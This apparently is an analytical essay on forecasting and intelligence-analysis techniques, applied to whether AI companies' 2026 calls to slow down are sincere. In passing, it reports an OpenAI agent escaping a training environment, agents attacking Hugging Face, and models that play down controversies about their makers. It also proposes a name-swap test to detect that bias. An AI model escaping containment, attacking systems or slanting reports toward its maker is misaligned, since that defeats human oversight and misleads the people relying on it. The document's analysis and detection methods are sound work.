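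*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) calls this kind of unsystematic error "noise" and argues that intelligence agencies have neglected it because they were preoccupied with bias. Averaging analysts' judgments reduces noise because some analysts err in one direction and some in the other, but it doesn't reduce a bias they all share. If ten analysts all believe the same misleading interview with a chief executive, their average judgment will be misleading too.

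A few analysts are enough to get most of the benefit. In the British experiment, averaging two analysts' probabilities was significantly better than using one analyst's, and averaging three was significantly better than two. Beyond three, each additional analyst made no significant difference. The researchers also tried giving more weight to analysts whose original probabilities came closer to adding up. This had helped in an earlier study of general-knowledge questions, but here it did slightly worse than a plain average.

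The analysts knew less than the 61% cut in error suggests. Mandel and colleagues also corrected and averaged random numbers, and the error fell by a similar amount. A single set of four random probabilities had an average error of 0.33. Averaging many corrected random sets gives 25% for each tribe, which has an error of about 0.135, or 59% less. The error falls because averaging pulls extreme answers towards the middle, and here the middle was not far from the truth.

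But averaging more random numbers never improved the ranking of the tribes, while adding more analysts did, so the analysts' answers must have contained some real information. They didn't contain much, because using only the tribes' shares of the population would have given an error almost as low, though it would have put the wrong tribe first.

The average of several forecasts can also be too close to 50%. Suppose three analysts start at 50%, and each reaches 70% using different, independent evidence. Their average is 70%, but combining the three pieces of evidence with Bayes' rule gives about 93%. An organisation can correct for this by moving its forecasts away from 50%, by an amount that would have improved its past forecasts. Mandel and Barnes found that such an adjustment would have removed much of the Canadian analysts' underconfidence. It would have made the forecasts of Friedman's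 overconfident NATO officials even worse, so an organisation needs a record of scored forecasts before it tries this.

ACH may even reduce the benefit of averaging. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* reports that, in the earlier experiment with correlated clues, averaged answers were more accurate before people used ACH than after, and that the gap widened as the researchers averaged more people's answers. This may be because ACH led people to make the same mistakes, which averaging can't cancel.

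### Training in Bayes' rule

Most people find Bayes' rule easier when they count cases instead of multiplying percentages. In a standard example, 1% of women screened for breast cancer have it, and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. In one study, 95 of 100 doctors greatly overestimated the chance that a woman with a positive result had cancer. The answer is easier to see with 1,000 women. Ten have cancer, and eight of them test positive. Of the other 990, about 95 test positive. So about 8 of the 103 women with positive results have cancer, just under 8%.

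The same kind of count gives the earlier 31% for the invented company that postponed a minor product. Of 1,000 companies, 130 would have postponed the product, and 40 of those 130, or 31%, would also delay the powerful model.

Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, taught this way of drawing trees to 43 trainees at a Canadian military intelligence school. Before and after a short tutorial, they solved eight problems about which of two groups a person belonged to, giving a probability for each group and then choosing one. The share of trainees who, in all eight problems, chose the group they had rated more likely rose from 53% before the tutorial to 83% after it. The average total of the two probabilities rose from 91% to 99%, closer to the correct 100%.

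This evidence is promising but limited. Mandel had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the first eight problems. The trainees took the second test immediately, though earlier studies had found that people taught with such trees still did well five weeks to three months later. The two groups were equally large in every problem, so the experiment didn't test whether the training stops people from ignoring unequal base rates, which had caused so much trouble in the tribes problem.

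Better evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran between 2011 and 2015. Thousands of volunteers forecast real political and economic events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly chose which of its volunteers to train in probability, including the use of base rates. The training took less than an hour, and those who received it scored roughly 6% to 11% better over the following year than those who didn't. The improvement was modest, but it came on questions whose answers nobody knew in advance.

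### Turning an intention into questions with dates

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities on the same questions and are scored once the answers are known. The questions have to be precise. In early 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file an initial registration statement for a share offering before 15 March, which is much easier to score than whether OpenAI "wanted" to go public.

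Suppose an analyst believes that a certain company means to let outsiders check its safety claims. As it stands, no event could prove this wrong. The analyst could replace it with questions such as these:

| Event | Deadline | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| An outside evaluator publishes its findings on a model the company has not released | 30 June 2027 | The evaluator's published report |
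| The company or an evaluator publishes a list of the requests for access that the company refused | 30 June 2027 | The list |
| An evaluator says publicly that the company made it remove an unfavourable conclusion | 31 December 2027 | The evaluator's statement |
| The company ends an evaluator's access before the agreed date | 31 December 2027 | A statement by either side |

Several people can then give a probability for each event, and anyone can calculate their Brier scores after the deadlines.

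These questions don't capture the company's motive. It might let evaluators publish because it believes in outside scrutiny, because it expects a law to require it, or because a large customer insists. The table would look the same in all three cases, and no later event will formally settle which motive was the real one. The choice of questions also depends on the analyst's judgment about which events matter. A company could do well on all four and still hide its most worrying results, especially if it knew what the analyst was counting.

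Analysts can recover part of what is lost by comparing the predictions of rival theories. Suppose one analyst thinks the company believes in scrutiny and gives the list of refused requests a 70% chance of appearing. Another thinks the company only wants good publicity and gives it 20%. If the list appears, that favors the first theory by a likelihood ratio of 3.5. After ten or twenty such questions, the evidence may strongly favor one theory. That theory could still be wrong about the motive, but it would better predict what the company does next.

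Tournaments can also beat ordinary intelligence reports, according to a 2018 study by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner. They found that a classified US prediction market, where analysts could see their combined forecast, was substantially more accurate than conventional reports on the same questions. But most of the reports gave their forecasts in words, so the researchers had to ask readers what probabilities those words implied. Mandel later argued that it was too soon to say the market was better, a dispute that numerical forecasts in the reports would have prevented.

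### Assumptions, red teams and indicators

Most other structured techniques have been tested even less than ACH. Mandel and Tetlock quote Heuer's 2010 reply to people who wanted experiments on ACH: "Do we really need an empirical analysis of these two points?" He thought common sense was enough to show that considering several hypotheses and looking for inconsistent evidence would usually help.

A key-assumptions check asks analysts to list what they are taking for granted and consider what would happen if it were false. The case for it rests mainly on past failures. Kent's board assumed that Moscow understood American anger about Cuba, and Israeli intelligence assumed that Egypt would wait for better aircraft and missiles. But investigators identified those assumptions afterwards, and a list made at the time would have included many others that were true. In the tribes experiment, analysts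 who used ACH were much more likely to check how far their conclusion depended on a few assumptions, but they were no more accurate.

The check is probably more useful with numbers attached, because the analyst can then see how much an assumption matters. Suppose an analyst thinks a company has an 80% chance of keeping a promise if its founders stay in control and a 30% chance if they don't. If the founders have a 90% chance of staying in control, the overall probability that the company keeps its promise is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30%, or 75%. If they have only a 60% chance, the overall probability falls to 60%.

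Red teams argue against the prevailing view or try to reason as the other side would. Experiments on the simplest version, in which one person plays devil's advocate, are moderately encouraging. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review, which drew largely on business problems, found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups produced more and better solutions when someone sincerely disagreed than when someone was only playing the part. For assessments of an AI company, this suggests inviting a critic who sincerely distrusts the company and a supporter who sincerely trusts it.

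Sincere critics can also be wrong. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside hawks, known as Team B, reassess Soviet aims. The panel accused the agency of mirror-imaging and reached much more alarming conclusions. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice as many as the country actually had by that date. A red team is therefore most useful when it, like the analysts it criticises, has to put probabilities on checkable events.

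An indicator is useful only if it appears more often when the feared event is coming than when it isn't. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began an operation called RYaN to look for signs that NATO was preparing a nuclear attack. It told officers in London to count the lit windows at the Ministry of Defence at night and to watch for a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were not paid. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, said his colleagues reported alarming signs that they themselves didn't believe in, because Moscow had asked for them.

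Someone watching an AI company should first count how often a warning sign appeared in the past without the expected harm following. If the company cut short its safety testing before 8 of its last 20 launches and only one of those 8 went badly, another shortened test is a reason to look more closely, but not to expect the next launch to go badly.

In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) think the two most promising uses of AI for warning governments are tracking indicators of conflict and working out what might follow a sudden shock. They based this on interviews and a review of existing work rather than an experiment. They think one of the two main obstacles is modelling individual decisions, because people's intentions can be impulsive or opportunistic and are hard to discover even with good secret intelligence. That obstacle is at least as serious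 for a company whose plans depend on a few executives.

### What can AI models add?

AI models may help most with the first step of ACH, thinking of hypotheses. The benchmark *Before the Action* took its cases from research papers, financial filings, reports on computer failures and accident investigations. An AI model removed the conclusions, and the tested models proposed explanations or predictions from the remaining facts. Another model compared their answers in pairs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ranked highest, above the hypotheses extracted from the experts' documents.

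The result depends on the scoring method, since the experts' hypotheses came first when the judge gave each answer a separate mark from 1 to 5. Under both methods, the judge assessed whether the hypotheses were well grounded, insightful and useful, not whether they were true. Human experts who judged 1,500 of the pairs ranked the models almost exactly as the AI judge did, which makes the comparison between models more credible. However, GPT-5.4 had also prepared the cases, which might have given it an advantage.

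Structured techniques raised some models' scores and lowered others'. Kimi K2.5, one of the weakest models, gained 88 points, while Opus 4.6 lost nearly 60. About 360 points separated the best model from the worst. In some cases, models generated many plausible hypotheses while using the techniques but left most of them out of their final answers. An analyst who uses a model this way should therefore ask for the full list before the model shortens it. None of the cases was about a company's intentions, so a model might still miss hypotheses that a former employee would think of immediately.

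AI models have also become very good at ordinary forecasting questions. Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points over 99 questions in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported a gap of 0.26 points that summer. Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

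The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reached a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Its human forecasts date from 2024, so the humans and the models were not forecasting at the same time, but the Metaculus results don't have that problem.

Averaging the bots' forecasts helped only when the bots were good. In the summer tournament, the team of ten nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. An organisation would do better to average a few forecasters with strong records, whether people or models, than to average everyone it can find.

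Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. AI makes it practical to forecast hundreds of events for every large developer and update the numbers daily. Alexander says it is still uncertain how well AI's forecasting skill carries over to other kinds of question, such as what would happen if some condition were met. Such conditional questions are often the important ones about a developer's intentions, but they are harder to score because the condition may never arise.

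### Can a developer's model help to assess the developer?

Many of the best AI forecasters run on models made by the companies an analyst might want to assess. The winner of the spring tournament, which included the question about OpenAI's share offering, used OpenAI's GPT-5 among other tools. There is no evidence that this affected its forecasts. But experiments have shown that some models play down controversies about their makers, and a model could do the same when it assesses its maker's plans, even if nobody at the company intended it. It might leave out the hypothesis that its maker is insincere, or treat a broken promise as a reasonable change of policy.

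Checking forecasts against events would be a slow way to detect such a bias. If a model's forecasts favoured its maker by 5 percentage points on average, an analyst would need about 500 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it, for forecasts of around 20% or 80%. Swapping the names is much faster. The analyst gives the model the same facts twice, once with its maker's name and once with a competitor's, and compares the two probabilities. If the differences typically vary by about 10 points between pairs, around 30 pairs would be enough. The test works best with invented or little-known cases, because a model may recognise a famous one even with the name changed.

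Comparing answers from several developers' models also helps, although a competitor's model might be biased the other way, and models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. A person should check the original documents, particularly for evidence the models left out.

If a regulator sends its questions to a model on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to learn which documents the regulator has and which indicators it is watching. Contracts can forbid the developer from looking, but the regulator can avoid the problem by running an open-weight model on its own machines. That model may be somewhat less capable, but the loss is probably worth accepting when sorting confidential evidence about the developer. The regulator can still use the stronger models for questions that reveal nothing.

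## What do the methods say about the AI companies' calls to slow down?

On the morning of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay asking the whole AI industry, Anthropic included, to slow down. By evening the leaders of three competitors had backed him (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

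In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that a more capable version of the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed first putting outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then setting common limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. Anthropic promised to bring in outside evaluators at once. Amodei added that a coordinated slowdown would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

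On 30 November Amodei outlined a law that, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), would require risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help to build the next. The government could also block training or releases. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and prove that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

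### What would each company do if a rule cost it its lead?

Most of the argument since September has been about whether the companies are sincere. That is a poor question for ACH. Both ACH and Bayes' rule, as used here, need hypotheses that exclude one another, but sincerity and self-interest can go together. Amodei might fear a catastrophe and also want rules that his competitors would find harder to meet. An analyst could give the first an 80% chance and the second 70% without contradiction, and evidence for one would then not count against the other.

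Analysts can avoid the problem by asking what a company would do in a specific situation. For example, what would it do if Congress were about to pass a binding rule in 2027, such as the 60-to-90-day wait, that would make the company lose its lead?

| Hypothesis | What the company would do |
|---|---|
| Accepts alone | Support the rule even if some main rivals escape it |
| Accepts if it binds rivals | Support the rule only if it binds its main rivals too |
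| Incumbents' rules | Oppose this rule even if it binds main rivals, but support rules that burden newcomers more |
| Promotion | Oppose any binding rule that came close to passing, having used the warnings mainly to promote itself |

A company can do only one of these, whatever mix of fear and ambition motivates it. The list may still be incomplete. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants to make the most advanced AI illegal. A company that feared a ban might support the 90-day wait until the threat passed, and then oppose the wait.

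The condition also means different things for different companies. A wait that applies only to the most capable models would slow the leaders and help everyone else catch up, whereas a common cap on the growth of computing power would tend to preserve the current ranking. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means, and that calling for it is much easier than defending a particular mechanism. A company that endorses pacing in general has not yet agreed to give anything up.

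### Alexander, Karpf and Sacks

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that the cynical explanations are clearly false, whether they involve hype, distraction from smaller harms or regulatory capture. He points to a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI who now campaign about the danger. (Hinton worked at Google until 2023, so he is a less independent example than Bengio.)

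Alexander's best evidence predates Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, so Amodei could hardly have been promoting the company. In 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a long debate about the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said he was worried about an arms race between AI companies and hoped that someone could make them cooperate.

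Alexander adds that these plots would be incredibly dumb, and some evidence supports him. If frightening people were obviously good marketing, we would expect every AI company to do it, but in July the heads of Meta and Nvidia argued for spreading powerful AI more widely, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. The warnings have also annoyed the government. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that the industry's leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability". On the other hand, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, so investors don't seem to mind, though we can't tell from one day's price how much of the rise came from the announcement.

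David Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, accepts most of what Alexander is trying to prove. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, though he doesn't credit Altman or Musk with the same sincerity. But he complains that Amodei's concern gives way to commercial ambition. Anthropic did not delay its stock-market listing, and he says all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic and could be revised whenever they got in its way. He also doubts that embedded evaluators can work without government backing. Bank supervisors matter because the government can fine the bank, he argues, whereas evaluators paid a fraction of an engineer's salary will eventually apply for a job at the company they are checking.

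Alexander and Karpf are mostly answering different questions. Evidence that Amodei believes his warnings counts against the promotion hypothesis, but it does little to show which rules Anthropic would accept. Karpf's argument about enforcement has weakened somewhat since September, because Amodei has now asked for government power to block training. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's proposed framework would also require evaluators with no financial ties to the company, and a system for assigning them so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient. But Anthropic gives up much less by asking for these rules than it would by obeying them.

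The Trump adviser David Sacks argues that regulatory capture explains the calls. He says big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs in Amodei's plan, and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Fixed costs do weigh more on small companies. A $5 million audit would cost 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, and 25% for a company with $20 million. How much this matters depends on whom the law covers. If it covered only frontier developers, most small companies would pay nothing, though a newcomer approaching the frontier would still bear the cost.

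In September Sacks also dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick. He was right to name a test in advance. Anthropic then voluntarily delayed its next model by six weeks, but Sacks still called the November plan regulatory capture. The delay may have been too short to pass his test, but he hadn't said how long it needed to be.

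### The matrix for Anthropic

The rest of the evidence on Anthropic is mixed. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 28 July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary. Amodei and two of his co-founders signed it, according to Fortune (2026), and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. But in mid-August Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

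In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, probably giving up shares worth millions of dollars. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for superintelligence.

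The listing went ahead on 19 November and raised $81 billion (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amodei announced the training delay and said Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on improving later ones (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). The company also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

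Amodei's position on other laws would be more surprising from a company that wants protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with a federal law should not shield a company from lawsuits. Anthropic took a similar position in June, when its *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own proposals.

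The ratings below use Heuer's pluses and minuses. They are judgments, and other analysts would change some of them.

| Evidence on Anthropic | Source | Accepts alone | Accepts if it binds rivals | Incumbents' rules | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei gave warnings in 2013 and 2017 | Alexander | + | + | + | − |
| Many unaffiliated researchers share the concern | Alexander | + | + | + | + |
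| Amodei and two co-founders signed the staff letter | Fortune | + | + | + | + |
| In August the company said it need not slow down | Axios | − | + | + | + |
| Coxon resigned, calling the company irresponsible | Axios | − | + | + | + |
| The stock-market listing went ahead | ABC News | − | + | + | + |
| Amodei wants stricter state laws allowed and liability kept | Mowshowitz | + | + | −− | − |
| Amodei wants the government able to block training and releases | VandeHei and Allen | + | + | − | − |
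| The company delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | ABC News | + | + | − | − |
| Its own wait is 14 days, against 60 to 90 in the law it proposes | Lotz | −− | + | + | + |
| **Inconsistency score** | | **−5** | **0** | **−4** | **−4** |

ACH therefore favours the hypothesis that Anthropic would accept a costly rule if it bound rivals too. An analyst should be suspicious of that column having no minuses, because the hypothesis lies between the extremes, like "minor terrorist actions" in Heuer's Iraq example.

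Heuer would tell analysts to set aside the survey and the staff letter, because both fit every hypothesis. The researchers surveyed would have given the same answers whatever Anthropic planned to do. The survey is still useful in the public argument, because it shows that people can fear AI without owning shares in an AI company.

### Do the numbers agree?

Several rows share a cause. Signing the letter, defending liability and asking for government power to block training express one public position that the same few executives chose. Anthropic saw no need to slow down in August, Coxon left in September because he thought the company was racing, and it raised money in November to keep going. All three could follow from one decision to continue competing. The table below therefore counts each group of related rows once. Its percentages are illustrative and give the probability of seeing the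 evidence if the hypothesis is true.

| Evidence on Anthropic, merged | Accepts alone | Accepts if it binds rivals | Incumbents' rules | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warnings | 60% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Policy positions in 2026 | 70% | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| Went on competing until November | 20% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| A six-week delay, but only a 14-day wait | 30% | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| **All four together** | **2.5%** | **10.1%** | **1.3%** | **1.1%** |

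The three policy positions, merged into one item of evidence, have a likelihood ratio of 2.3 (70% to 30%) in favour of a company that would accept the rule if it also bound rivals, over one that wants rules that favour incumbents. Counting the positions as three separate items would raise the ratio to about 13.

An analyst who starts by giving each of the four hypotheses 25% would end with a 67% chance that Anthropic would accept the rule if it bound rivals. The poor record of AI companies' pause pledges is a reason to start that hypothesis lower. A sceptic might give it 15%, incumbents' rules 50%, promotion 30% and accepting alone 5%. The same evidence would then raise the sceptic's estimate that Anthropic would accept a rule binding rivals to 58%, and lower the estimate for incumbents' rules to 24%.

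That is a large change of mind for someone who began 80% sure that self-interest was the explanation. It depends on taking Anthropic's recent words and actions at face value.

### Could the delay be staged?

Nobody could have staged the warnings of 2013 for Anthropic's benefit, and a company has little reason to stage a researcher's angry resignation. But it could stage policy positions and a short delay. If companies with self-interested plans took such positions and made such delays as often as a company that would accept the rule if it bound rivals, the merged table's figures for incumbents' rules and promotion would rise to 70% in the second row and 40% in the fourth.

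| | Accepts alone | Accepts if it binds rivals | Incumbents' rules | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal start** | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| After the evidence | 17% | 67% | 8% | 7% |
| After the evidence, allowing for imitation | 10% | 41% | 32% | 16% |
| **Sceptic's start** | 5% | 15% | 50% | 30% |
| After the evidence | 5% | 58% | 24% | 13% |
| After the evidence, allowing for imitation | 2% | 22% | 58% | 17% |

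If self-interested companies always imitate, the sceptic learns very little. The two self-interested explanations fall only from 80% to about 76% in total.

Much therefore depends on how far the delay set Anthropic back. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would now use its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn, in which case the delay did little to weaken Anthropic's position relative to OpenAI. A third expected a whistleblower to expose the pause if it were a sham.

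Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and says the delay will continue if the company isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people to safety work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. That would be harder to fake than a date, because those people know what they are working on. METR's staff have desks at Anthropic and could probably establish what the computers did during the delay. The check on computing power that the company dropped would also have helped.

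Two conclusions hold in every version of the calculation. The first is that Anthropic probably would not accept a rule that made it lose its lead while its main rivals escaped. The probability that it would accept is at most 17%. Amodei more or less says this himself in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. The second conclusion is that promotion is not the main explanation for the calls to slow down. Its probability falls from either starting point, even when the calculation allows for imitation, because of the early warnings.

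Analysts with different assumptions will disagree about whether a company would accept a costly rule that also binds its rivals or would back only rules that favour incumbents. Those who trust the delay as evidence will favour the first view, and those who don't will favour the second. More evidence about Amodei's beliefs won't settle the question, because the chief executive of either kind of company could be sincerely afraid.

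### Is OpenAI different?

Altman also gave early warnings. In February 2015, some months before OpenAI's founding, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Brockman's early record is less reassuring. Alexander cites a New Yorker account by Page Hedley, whom Amodei had hired in 2017 as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley suggested a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid an arms race, and Brockman reportedly kept asking, "How do we win?" This is one person's memory of old arguments, so it deserves only a little weight.

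OpenAI's political activity is harder to reconcile with its proposals. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Brockman was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports industry-friendly AI policies, and that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was considered a force behind it. In September, Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require outside audits. Leading the Future had opposed Bores's run for Congress, so he is not a neutral source, but analysts can check much of what he says against legislative records.

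OpenAI paused some work in August after finding that its Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment, which OpenAI said came "at a real competitive cost". Between the two pauses, it released Astra to the public. Three days after the release, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Because the pauses followed incidents, they show less about OpenAI's plans than an unforced delay would.

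Altman also postponed OpenAI's own listing, saying the company had too much safety work to do. Karpf would presumably count that in OpenAI's favour, though companies also postpone listings for financial reasons.

These percentages are illustrative too.

| Evidence on OpenAI, merged | Accepts alone | Accepts if it binds rivals | Incumbents' rules | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's early warning | 50% | 50% | 40% | 25% |
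| Political donations and lobbying against audits | 5% | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Two pauses with a release between them, and a postponed listing | 60% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| A proposal with no limit, checker or penalty | 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| **Result from an equal start** | **4%** | **26%** | **40%** | **30%** |
| **Result without the political row** | **23%** | **39%** | **23%** | **15%** |

The incumbents' rules hypothesis narrowly ranks first, but leaving out the row of political evidence changes the order. An analyst might have good reasons to discount that row. Brockman donated his own money, and he also signed the November proposal, so his actions count as evidence on both sides. OpenAI may also have changed its mind after the summer's incidents, in which case its spring lobbying is weak evidence of its intentions in 2027. If the lobbying continues next year, a change of mind will no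 longer be a good reason to discount it.

Anthropic also lobbied against testing and auditing rules that California had proposed. If an analyst added this to Anthropic's evidence and treated it as harshly as OpenAI's political activity, Anthropic's 67% would fall to about 59%. A stricter standard for OpenAI therefore doesn't fully explain the difference between the two companies.

### Google DeepMind and SpaceX

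Hassabis has supported every stage of the campaign, but none of his statements commits Google to a large sacrifice. In July he proposed a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, with voluntary tests that could later become binding. On 30 November he endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. A company in any of the four categories could let its most famous scientist say these things. Hassabis is Alphabet's chief scientist, not its chief executive, so an analyst would also need to know whether the people who run Alphabet agree with him.

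Musk's support is even weaker evidence. Berkowitz writes that Musk had not joined earlier industry calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, and he founded xAI the same year. If his company is behind the leaders, a rule that slowed only the most capable models would help it. For both Google and SpaceX, the analyst's probabilities should stay close to where they started.

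### What would separate the hypotheses?

The companies risked little by making their September statements, partly because nobody in power seemed likely to act on them. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported at the time that neither President Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act. This is about to change, because Democrats take control of both houses in January, as Parekh (2026) points out in *AI*. A company that endorses a bill with a real chance of passing risks much more than one that endorsed an idea in September.

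| By | Event to look for | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2027 | METR or another outsider reports what Anthropic's training computers did during the delay | Idle machines or safety work would count against a staged delay; ordinary training of other models would count for one |
| 28 February 2027 | OpenAI proposes a number for its first limit and names a body to check it | Would count against promotion |
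| 30 June 2027 | A company publicly supports the text of a bill that contains outside audits or a wait of at least 60 days and covers its own models | Would favour accepting rules that bind rivals over wanting incumbents' rules |
| 31 July 2027 | Federal filings show new donations by Brockman to Leading the Future in the first half of the year | Would count against a change of mind at OpenAI |
| 31 December 2027 | Anthropic lengthens its own wait from 14 days to at least 60 with no law requiring it | Would favour accepting alone |
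| 31 December 2027 | A company still supports a costly rule after Congress has rejected a harsher one | Would count against support given only to avoid a ban |

Support for a specific bill would probably be the most useful of these. Suppose a company that would accept a rule binding its rivals has an 80% chance of endorsing such a bill, and a company that wants rules favouring incumbents has a 20% chance. An endorsement by Anthropic would then have a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of acceptance. Even the sceptic who allowed for imitation, and who gave 58% probability to a wish for rules favouring incumbents and 22% to acceptance, would then favour acceptance by about 3 to 2.

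The endorsement would be no better evidence than the ones in September unless the bill put the company at some disadvantage. Analysts would also need to look beyond lobbying disclosures, because companies have to disclose which bills they lobbied on but not which side they took. Amendments and letters to committees are more informative. If a company endorses the bill in public while its lobbyists write to ask for a 14-day wait instead of a 60-day one, the letters are better evidence of what it would accept.
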